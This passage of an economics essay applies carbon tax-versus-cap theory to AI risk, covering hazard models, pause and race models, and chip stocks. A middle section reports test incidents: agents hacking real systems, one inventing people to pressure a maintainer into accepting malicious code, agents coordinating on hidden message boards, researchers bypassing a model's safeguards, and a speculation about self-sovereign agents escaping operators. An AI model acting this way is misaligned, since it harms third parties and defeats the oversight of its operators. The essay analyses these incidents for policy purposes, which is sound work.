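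The case for a cap depends heavily on the assumption that shocks are permanent. Karp and Traeger defend it by arguing that regulators can see booms and recessions and adjust the policy to them, so technology is the main thing they cannot see. But if a shock faded by even 1% a year, φ at the estimated adoption share of 0.3 would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3. The tax would then be better in the baseline case, though the cap would still be better in the other three. With Newell and Pizer's year-to-year correlation of 0.8, φ would be at most about 0.1 and the tax would be better in all four cases.

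Other economists assume that shocks are less persistent. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2018), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*, consider a small positive correlation between shocks in successive periods most realistic. The case for a carbon cap is therefore strong only if the shocks that regulators cannot see are nearly permanent. Karp and Traeger themselves conclude that caps are not always better, but that the case for a tax is weaker than economists had thought.

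Their model also rules out a large rebound, so a clean invention always lowers future emissions. If the invention raised emissions instead, φ would be negative and the link would favour a tax, so the sign of φ needs to be considered separately for AI.

### Policies fixed in advance and policies revised each period

Newell and Pizer's correlation factor applies when the regulator fixes the whole path of the policy at the start. Hoel and Karp found that letting the regulator revise the policy favours taxes, because the regulator can correct each overshoot in the next period, and shorter periods give the stock less time to drift from its intended level. But they assumed that shocks in different periods were unrelated, which makes φ zero.

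Revising the policy does not remove φ, because φ depends on later emissions responding to the shock. A future regulator who sees that restriction has become cheap will tighten the policy, which will make the stock smaller. If binding caps were fixed for all later years, an invention would not change future emissions and φ would be zero. In Karp and Traeger's baseline, revising the policy every year instead of every five years cuts the slope term from 0.014 to 0.003, but φ stays at about 0.16 if adoption is immediate. Firms also adopt less of an invention in one year than in five, which raises φ. Frequent revision therefore helps the case for a tax much less when shocks are permanent.

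Karp and Traeger consider only policies that can be revised, since no government can make its successors ignore decades of new information. How strict those successors are expected to be also affects whether a tax or a cap is better. Karp notes that lax policy, now and in future, makes the lifetime harm from a ton of emissions rise more steeply with the stock, which favours a cap.

Gerlagh and Heijmans propose a rule that adjusts the tax or the cap as soon as permit prices change. If firms can trade permits for future use, today's prices reflect the costs they expect later, so the rule can avoid the loss that comes from the regulator knowing less than firms do. In their model, both a tax and a cap adjusted this way approach the best outcome achievable with the available information as the number of trading periods grows. The choice between them then matters much less than whether the policy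 responds to permit prices.

### When other countries do not regulate

Countries set carbon policy separately, but their emissions add to one global stock. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) extends Karp and Traeger's model to a world in which one bloc of countries regulates carbon and the other does not. New technology reaches both blocs, so a clean invention lowers the future stock more than it would if only the regulated bloc used it. If the two blocs have the same cost slope and the unregulated one is k times as large, the damage curve shifts 1 + k times as far. A large unregulated bloc therefore strengthens the case for a cap in the regulated bloc.

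When both blocs choose a policy and respond to each other, the choice depends on their relative size and on how quickly firms adopt inventions. In simulations where firms adopt a quarter of an invention at first, two blocs of similar size both choose caps. If the blocs differ greatly in size, the large one prefers a cap but the small one prefers a tax, because it bears less of the harm and swings in the stock matter less to it. With nearly immediate adoption, both blocs choose taxes whatever their size.

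## Whether danger follows the level, the increase or the activity

The carbon models measure harm in dollars a year, but many people who worry about AI have in mind a single event that either happens or doesn't, such as a permanent loss of human control. For such an event, the useful quantity is the hazard rate h, the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The chance of surviving several years is the product of the yearly chances of survival, 1 − h, where h is the chance of catastrophe in a given year. When h is small, this is close to e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly rates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. After a year, H is 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe is about 11%, a little below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. If h stays at any fixed level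 above zero, H grows without limit and the chance of catastrophe approaches 100%. Long-run survival requires h to fall towards zero fast enough for H to stay finite.

Multiplying h by the size of the loss gives an expected harm per year, so marginal damage and its slope b are still defined. As long as the chance of the loss is small, b is close to zero if h rises in proportion to the quantity that drives it, and positive if h rises more than proportionally.

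### One path under three assumptions

Suppose someone adds 10 units a year for five years to a stock that never decays, and then stops. The danger depends on what h responds to. In the invented example below, h takes one of three forms.

- Activity form: each unit added carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in that year only, like a machine that can explode only while it runs.
- Level form: each unit in the stock adds 0.02% to h every year, like barrels in a store of explosives.
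- Increase form: the catastrophe happens when the stock first passes an unknown threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units. Loading a bridge of unknown strength is similar.

| Year | Stock | h, activity form | h, level form | h, increase form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 20 | 1% | 0.4% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.03% |
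| 5 | 50 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.04% |
| Each later year | 50 | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Total chance by year 5 | | 4.9% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Total chance by year 55 | | 4.9% | 41% | 5.0% |

The level form looks the safest of the three at the end of year 5, but fifty years later it is by far the most dangerous, even though nobody has added to the stock since year 5. In the increase form, h rises slowly because each year without a collapse rules out the lowest remaining values for the threshold.

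The activity and increase forms give almost the same numbers here because every unit of activity raises the stock to a new high. They differ once the stock decays. At a decay rate of 20%, someone who has built up 50 units must add 10 a year to stay at that level. The activity and level forms then both give a hazard of 1% a year, but the increase form gives zero because the stock never passes its previous peak.

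Decay also limits the danger that remains after a stop. If the 50 units shrink by 20% a year, h in the level form falls to 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. The chance of a catastrophe over all later years is then about 4%. Without decay, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

Removing half the stock after year 5 would halve h in the level form and lower the total chance by year 55 to about 24%. It would change nothing in the activity form. In the increase form, it would not make the following years safer, but someone could later add the 25 units back without danger.

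That last conclusion holds only if the catastrophe follows as soon as the stock crosses the threshold. If a bridge can take years to fail under a load that is too heavy, a few years without a collapse after the last addition don't prove the load is safe.

### Catastrophes in environmental economics

Economists had to separate these cases when they studied pollution and natural resources. Gan cites a line of work, starting with Cropper (1976) and continuing with Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996), in which the chance of a catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls.

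If a town pumps water from a coastal aquifer, seawater may break in once the water falls below some level that nobody knows in advance. The town has already tested every level down to the current one, so it can avoid this catastrophe completely by letting the water fall no further. But if the danger depends partly on chance, as with pollution spreading from nearby, no level is completely safe, though some are safer than others.

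*Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty*, a 1998 article, calls an event endogenous if its cause is a hidden threshold and exogenous if chance plays a part. With endogenous events, there is a range of levels at which the best policy is to keep the stock where it is, because going further risks crossing the threshold and retreating brings no extra safety. With exogenous events, the best resting points are isolated levels, because every change in the stock changes the danger.

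An endogenous event always justifies more conservation, but an exogenous one is certain to justify it only if the event is reversible. If an exogenous event would end all use of the resource, the chance that it will happen anyway is also a reason to use more of the resource now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Gan applies it to AI. State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with each month spent at that capability. Step risk, which other writers call transition risk, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability.

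State risk corresponds to danger that follows the level, and transition risk to danger that follows the increase. The pair has no separate term for danger that follows the activity. Gan counts the danger from models in use as state risk, because a model has more chances to cause harm the longer it runs. But if the operator can switch off every copy, that danger ends when the activity stops.

### Why faster progress can reduce state risk

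Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk of human extinction, or an equally permanent disaster, is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. They object to earlier studies that treated stagnation as perfectly safe, because some risky technologies already exist.

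Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) prove the basic result in an earlier version of the paper. They assume that h depends only on the level of technology and that society will pass through every level in a fixed order, so moving faster only shortens the time spent at each level. If v is the speed of progress, a level adds h/v to the cumulative hazard, so a higher v means a smaller total.

For example, suppose society spends ten years at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, ten at a level with 0.5% and ten more at 0.1%, after which the danger ends. The cumulative hazard is 0.07. At double speed, each stage lasts five years and the cumulative hazard is 0.035. In years 6 to 10, though, people on the faster path face a hazard of 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%.

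A temporary acceleration can lower total risk only if that risk was finite to begin with. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain on the original path, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible.

Stopping permanently keeps h at its current level, which makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a return to the technology of 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again. Repeating that century enough times would presumably end in disaster.

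In the example with 50 units, slower accumulation is safer. Adding 5 units a year for ten years gives a 5.4% chance of catastrophe by year 10 in the level form, compared with 7.7% for adding 10 a year for five years and then holding the stock at 50. This does not contradict the proof, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, and speed helps only when later technology is safer. The comparison here ends after ten years, and every extra unit makes the world more dangerous.

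### When each advance carries its own risk

Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation. If society is going to draw a hundred balls, drawing them faster brings any disaster forward but doesn't change the total risk. Stopping after fifty would lower the risk, because the other fifty would stay in the urn.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making h proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) is a constant. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, so the risk from passing through a level is proportional to v^(ζ−1). The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress.

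| Power ζ | Change in h | Time at each level | Total risk from the same advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | None | Half | Half |
| 1 (each advance has a fixed risk) | Doubles | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Half | Doubles |

A value above 1 means that running two experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after the other. This would be true, for instance, if researchers could use what went wrong in one experiment to make the next one safer.

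State and transition risk can occur together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all" (2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

The safest speed can be positive but slow. Suppose the hazard is s + kv², where v is the speed, s is the state risk and k sets the size of the transition risk. Each level then adds s/v + kv to the cumulative hazard. This sum is smallest when v is the square root of s/k. Reducing the state risk to a quarter therefore halves the safest speed, and if the state risk is tiny, the safest speed is close to zero.

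The relative size of the two risks therefore matters more than whether both exist. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks the state risks of waiting without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk from AI itself. The post gives this as a main reason he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

### Jones's models and the race to build AGI

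*Life and Growth*, a 2016 article by the economist Charles Jones, models the risk that researchers will discover a deadly technology while looking for useful ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this model "Russian roulette" and show that it corresponds to ζ = 1, as does Jones's 2024 model of AI risk. Both models take the increase form, in which total risk depends directly on the level at which society stops, but not on how fast it gets there.

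When to stop depends heavily on how much people still gain from becoming richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) finds that accepting remarkably large existential risks can be optimal if a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If such a rise is worth less to richer people, there is less reason to accept those risks for further growth.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given. A single risk occurs at the end of a period, and spending during the period can reduce it. In the baseline, the period lasts ten years, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output on safety would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year.

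Jones's formula implies that this spending lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the period lasted twenty years and society spent the same share of output each year, the risk would fall to about 0.56%. Speed can therefore matter even when the danger comes entirely from a single advance, because more time before the advance allows more safety work.

Competition can change how much safety work firms do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety work lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. The danger comes with reaching AGI, so it also follows the increase in this model, but its size depends on how firms divide their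 resources beforehand.

Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk that comes with AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower that risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. The arrival date alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AGI will be.

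### When safety improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose h is the product of a technology level, which makes the world more dangerous as it rises, and a safety factor, which falls as policies and protective tools improve. After t years, the technology level is (1 + t)^k and the safety factor is (1 + t)^(−2). The safety factor depends only on the calendar, so faster technological progress doesn't bring those improvements forward.

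The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1, which makes survival possible, and infinite if k is above 1. Suppose h starts at 1% a year. With k = 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.8% over the first hundred years and never exceeds 2%. With k = 1.5, it is about 17% over the first hundred years and eventually approaches 100%. The hazard falls every year in both cases, but with k = 1.5 it falls too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

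The original result applies to a balanced acceleration, which brings forward all causes of danger and all sources of protection together. A tax or cap on AI alone would be unbalanced because it would slow AI relative to other kinds of progress, including progress on some defences against AI. It could also delay safety work that needs advanced models. The state-risk proof doesn't show which effect is larger.

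Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines state risk, transition risk and safety knowledge in one formula:

h = (state risk + transition risk per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−Z)

Here h is a monthly rate, and Z is the stock of safety knowledge, which researchers build up over time. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36. If a developer pauses, the transition risk stops at once, while the state risk continues at the capability already reached but falls as safety knowledge grows.

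At Gan's rate of learning, each extra month of pausing removes about 8% of the later hazard but adds a month of state risk at the current level. A one-month pause therefore lowers total risk if that month's state risk is less than about 8% of the later hazard. Pausing is most useful before a dangerous period and least useful when current models are already nearly as dangerous as any that will follow.

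Gan's scenario covers what he calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with state and transition risk contributing equally. The duration and the 75% probability are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months or so.

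In this scenario, three competing laboratories choose the full-speed path. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. The chance falls so much because most of the danger comes near the end, when the slower path has produced much more safety knowledge. The figures illustrate how the forces interact and are not estimates of actual risk.

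The result reverses if state risk, before allowing for safety knowledge, is the same at every capability level and there is no transition risk, because slowing down then only makes the dangerous period longer. This reversal also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the same state risk continued afterwards, the speed of takeoff would make no difference. Slowing down would then help only if later levels were more dangerous or the advances themselves carried risk.

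### Whether danger eventually falls

A technology that has so far made the world more dangerous may not eventually make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their basic model gives no reason to expect that it will, so anyone who speeds up progress based on the model is relying on what they call "blind hope". They therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce h.

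In this extended version, new technology always raises h if policy stays the same, but it also makes people richer. As their incomes grow, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and survival more, so the government spends a larger share of potential income on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Pollution in some countries followed the same pattern, rising with early industrial growth and falling once people could afford to clean up.

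The curve does not guarantee survival. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same at every income. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, meaning that the value of such a rise falls with income. Otherwise, even the best policy doesn't reduce h quickly enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5 and a current hazard of 0.1% a year, which starts to fall about 25 years from now. In this example, the long-run chance of survival is about 65%. A jump of ten years along the technology path would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points if policy adjusted immediately.

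With transition risk, a government that responds to danger can also make faster progress safer. Once it has begun to limit consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly such limits reduce the hazard. With γ = 1.5 and the β of 2 from the paper's state-risk simulation, this threshold is 5. Speeding up could then lower total risk even if h rose with the square of the speed.

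Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result depends on safety measures that cover several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every biological experiment under way, however many there are. Safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself doesn't cover other laboratories' experiments, so it weakens the case for running experiments simultaneously. They think that in other plausible models, policy would probably not make faster progress safer.

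The philosopher David Thorstad questions the belief that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". *Summary*, a forum post about his work, reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for this belief but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties danger to consumption. If technology causes the most serious risks, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this criticism. The newer model treats technology as a direct source of danger, but it still relies on a government choosing the best safety policy.

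Governments may fall far short of the best response to existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the present response does. Poor policy can weaken or reverse the benefit of faster progress. Wealth might not make people more cautious either. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, Trammell said that new goods can reverse the link between wealth and willingness to give up consumption for safety, because they can make extra consumption more valuable again.

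Faster progress may also help some kinds of AI work more than others. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, raised the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that many people can work in parallel on an unsafe AGI more easily than on a safe one, and that the unsafe one gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, growth in research and computing speeds up the danger more than the protection against it.

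If the danger never falls far enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances, but the speed still affects when it happens. The average wait is a thousand years at a fixed hazard of 0.1% a year, and a hundred years at 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when long-run survival is impossible, faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Someone who doubts that technology will ever become safe enough can therefore have good reason to slow it down.

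## Training runs and deployments as sources of passing harm

An AI model can act only while computers are running it. If the developer keeps the only copy, the danger from training the model, testing it or letting customers use it should end when those computers stop. This is the argument for treating AI risk as a flow, with a hazard of the activity form. Several events in the summer of 2026 show how well this argument applies in practice.

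### Accidents during training and testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the most capable AI models can do. In July 2026 it gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

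Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Its figures imply that the behaviour occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Expected harm may therefore not be proportional to the number of runs, whereas it would be if each run carried a fixed chance of an accident.

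In the same month, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were meant to work separately but shared discoveries on unauthorised message boards, which let them do far more together than any of them could alone.

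This kind of cooperation affects the choice between taxes and caps, though OpenAI does not discuss either. If agents pool what they find, harm grows faster than the number of agents, so marginal damage has a positive slope b even though nothing carries over to the next year. Under Weitzman's rule, a cap is better than a tax for a pure flow if b exceeds c.

The number of runs is only a rough guide to the danger, however. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A tax per run would charge the same for a guarded run as for an unguarded one. A tax on compute could even discourage precautions that use compute. OpenAI's *Pacing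 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Pausing a flow removes the danger of the paused runs only while the pause lasts. Any protection afterwards has to come from what the developer did during the pause, which in OpenAI's case included strengthening isolation and widening monitoring.

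Developers can stop a flow only if they notice it. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of the activity later that month. The company didn't begin shutting down the evaluation runs until 19 July.

### Misuse of a hosted model

Someone who wants to misuse a model running on the developer's computers has to send it requests, and the developer can block harmful requests one by one. The harm therefore grows with the number of harmful requests that get through. Anthropic does this blocking with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger.

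A developer can also switch the whole model off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers held no copies of either model, so Anthropic had nothing to recall. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

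This is the best evidence that misuse of a hosted model is a flow, but the capability that had worried the government did not disappear with the two models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models, including some from other companies, several found the same vulnerabilities. A user who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to one of those models, and stopping one source of a flow reduces the total only if users do not switch to another. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes have a similar problem, because companies may move their computing to places that tax it less.

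### Errors by deployed agents

Agents working in businesses and homes can make mistakes even without an attacker. The harm scales with how many agents are running, how much they do and what they can access. Shutting them down prevents further mistakes.

A low error rate can still produce many errors when use is widespread. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the exchange could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a rate just below that, 100 million conversations would include nearly 100,000 such cases.

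In the economic model in Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people who rely on the same AI systems also suffer correlated failures. A hospital can cope with one faulty scheduling agent more easily than with all its agents failing at once. Correlated failures would make marginal damage rise with use, as with the agents that pooled their discoveries.

### What the incidents left behind

An accident can do lasting damage and still count as a flow for the choice between a tax and a cap. A road accident may injure someone for life, but a regulator can add up the lifetime cost and charge it to the year of the accident. This works as long as old injuries don't make new accidents more harmful, the way carbon already in the air makes each new ton more harmful. If the lasting harms simply add up, b is zero, and multiplying it by the persistence factor Ω still gives zero.

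The Hugging Face attackers obtained limited private data and some credentials, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. A stolen token is useless once its owner replaces it, so this part of the damage can decay within days. The theft of private data can't be undone, but it doesn't usually make the next theft worse.

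Some of what agents left behind made later runs more dangerous. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agents had left there, but other agents had already used some of it. In early July, OpenAI engineers rebuilt the software service that held the first message board, which happened to erase the board. Agents had a new one by 8 July. Erasing the messages gained the company only a few days because the activity that produced them continued.

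Knowledge of how to carry out an attack can last longer because it remains useful until someone repairs the weakness. Its decay rate therefore depends on the defenders. For example, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one of the flaws, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon had found.

A more serious leftover would be an agent that no longer needed its operator. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. They would keep running after every developer had stopped. If they earned more than their computers cost, their numbers could grow even if developers added no more, which amounts to a negative decay rate.

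Ball presents this as a possibility. AISI and OpenAI could still end the runs behind the July attacks, and OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An agent could outlast its operator only if it could run on a model elsewhere, so this danger depends largely on whether the developer keeps control of the weights.

### How dependence could accumulate

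Deployment might also cause lasting harm when every system works as intended. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases, because each addition seems minor on its own.

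Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to absorb another shock.

In the terms used for carbon, the stock is the unrepaired damage, and h depends on its level. If disruptions add 10 units of damage a year and society repairs half of the existing damage each year, the stock never exceeds 20 units. It can reach 200 if society repairs only 5%. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but expects fragility to grow overall, so her scenario requires slow repair.

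*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, states depend on citizens for taxes, and even dictators need human soldiers and police. If AI takes over this work, people lose bargaining power as workers and taxpayers, and votes and boycotts may achieve less. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, because companies and states that keep humans in charge would lose ground to competitors that do not.

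Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work have less reason to learn it, which makes automating it more attractive. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence effectively irreversible but think intervention is still possible now.

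No single training run or deployment causes this kind of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of its management must happen downstream, through how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met. The harm from carbon dioxide has no single source either, yet economists propose charging for each ton. AI has no unit comparable to the ton, since one deployment may train its users while another replaces them.

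Dependence can also make other harms harder to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch off a system but have no workable alternative to it. If a hospital shut down its AI agents, their errors would still end, but each year of reliance could make shutting them down harder.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models showed that a supplier can switch off a new model, but it did little to test how users would manage without one they had relied on for years. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and the company's older models remained available.

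### Whether people can reverse dependence

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people react. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

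These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that technology choices can become hard to reverse, as with the width of railway tracks. Organised workers or regulators would have to reverse the trend faster than competition advances it.

Loss of skill is easier to measure. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats human ability as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks as people delegate tasks. It cites a study in which experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find precancerous growths in the colon. When they worked without it again, their detection rate was 21% lower. In simulations, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved much more ability than the baseline.

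Park and colleagues conclude that complete dependence is nearly irreversible, because people with no remaining skill relearn extremely slowly. But in their equation, if people stopped delegating entirely, rebuilding a skill from zero to 95% of its maximum would take only about two and a half times as long as rebuilding it from half. The greater obstacle in the model is that people keep delegating as long as AI is better than they are. Park and colleagues also used the evidence from medicine and the other individual fields only to estimate how fast people forget, so it doesn't show how long recovery takes.

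Meng makes a more pessimistic assumption. In Meng's model, "cognitive debt" is the stock of work that people have produced with AI but could not reproduce or check themselves. It grows with interest, so it increases even if people stop using AI, unless they reduce it through deliberate practice. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the ratio of this debt to unaided ability. However, Meng assumes the interest rate, and the case for treating the debt as more persistent than carbon depends on it.

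Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much people have handed over, but not how easily they could take it back. Sharma and colleagues' conversation data measure new additions rather than the total. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to become more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated conversations with this potential above average, so their short-term preferences may not correct the problem.

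Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Losing a skill becomes a problem when people need it to understand their situation or act on their own values, or when the replacement fails and they have no other option.

The most direct way to measure dependence on AI would be to switch systems off. A hospital or bank could run regular drills without AI and record how long it takes to restore normal service, what that costs and how many staff can still do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends tested transition procedures, fallback systems and retained expertise to make interruptions less damaging. If service recovers within days, dependence behaves almost like a flow, but if recovery takes longer at each yearly drill, dependence is accumulating.

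## Chips and algorithms as accumulating stocks

Chips and training methods are the obvious candidates for something in AI that accumulates as carbon dioxide does. A company that halts a training run still has both, and every new model uses them. Chips are eventually retired, but a method can stay useful for as long as someone remembers it.

### Chips in place and calculations performed

The stock equation applies directly to chips. S is the computing capacity in place, measured in operations per second, q is the capacity added during the year, and δ is the share of existing capacity that owners retire each year. The calculations people run on those chips are a flow. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so a year's calculations depend on how many chips exist and how heavily people use them.

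Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that rate. One chip then performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would occupy about 8,000 such chips for a year or 32,000 for three months.

A limit on use therefore works faster than a limit on purchases. Halving the hours that owners run their chips would halve the number of calculations per year at once, whereas ending purchases would reduce it only as old chips left service.

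Service life determines how quickly that happens. If every chip lasts exactly five years and the fleet stays the same size, owners retire a fifth of it each year, so δ is 0.2. In a growing fleet most chips are young, and a smaller share reaches retirement. When purchases grow by a factor G each year and every chip lasts L years, the decay rate is

δ = (G − 1) / (G^L − 1)

The table applies this formula to assumed service lives and growth rates.

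| Service life | δ, constant purchases | δ, purchases growing 50% a year | δ, purchases doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 21% | 14% |
| 5 years | 20% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| 7 years | 14% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

With a seven-year life and yearly doubling of purchases, the stock of chips decays at about the rate that Newell and Pizer used for carbon dioxide, but only while purchases keep growing. If chips last five years and purchases double every year until everyone stops buying, 97% of the fleet is left one year later, 77% after three years, about half after four, and none after five.

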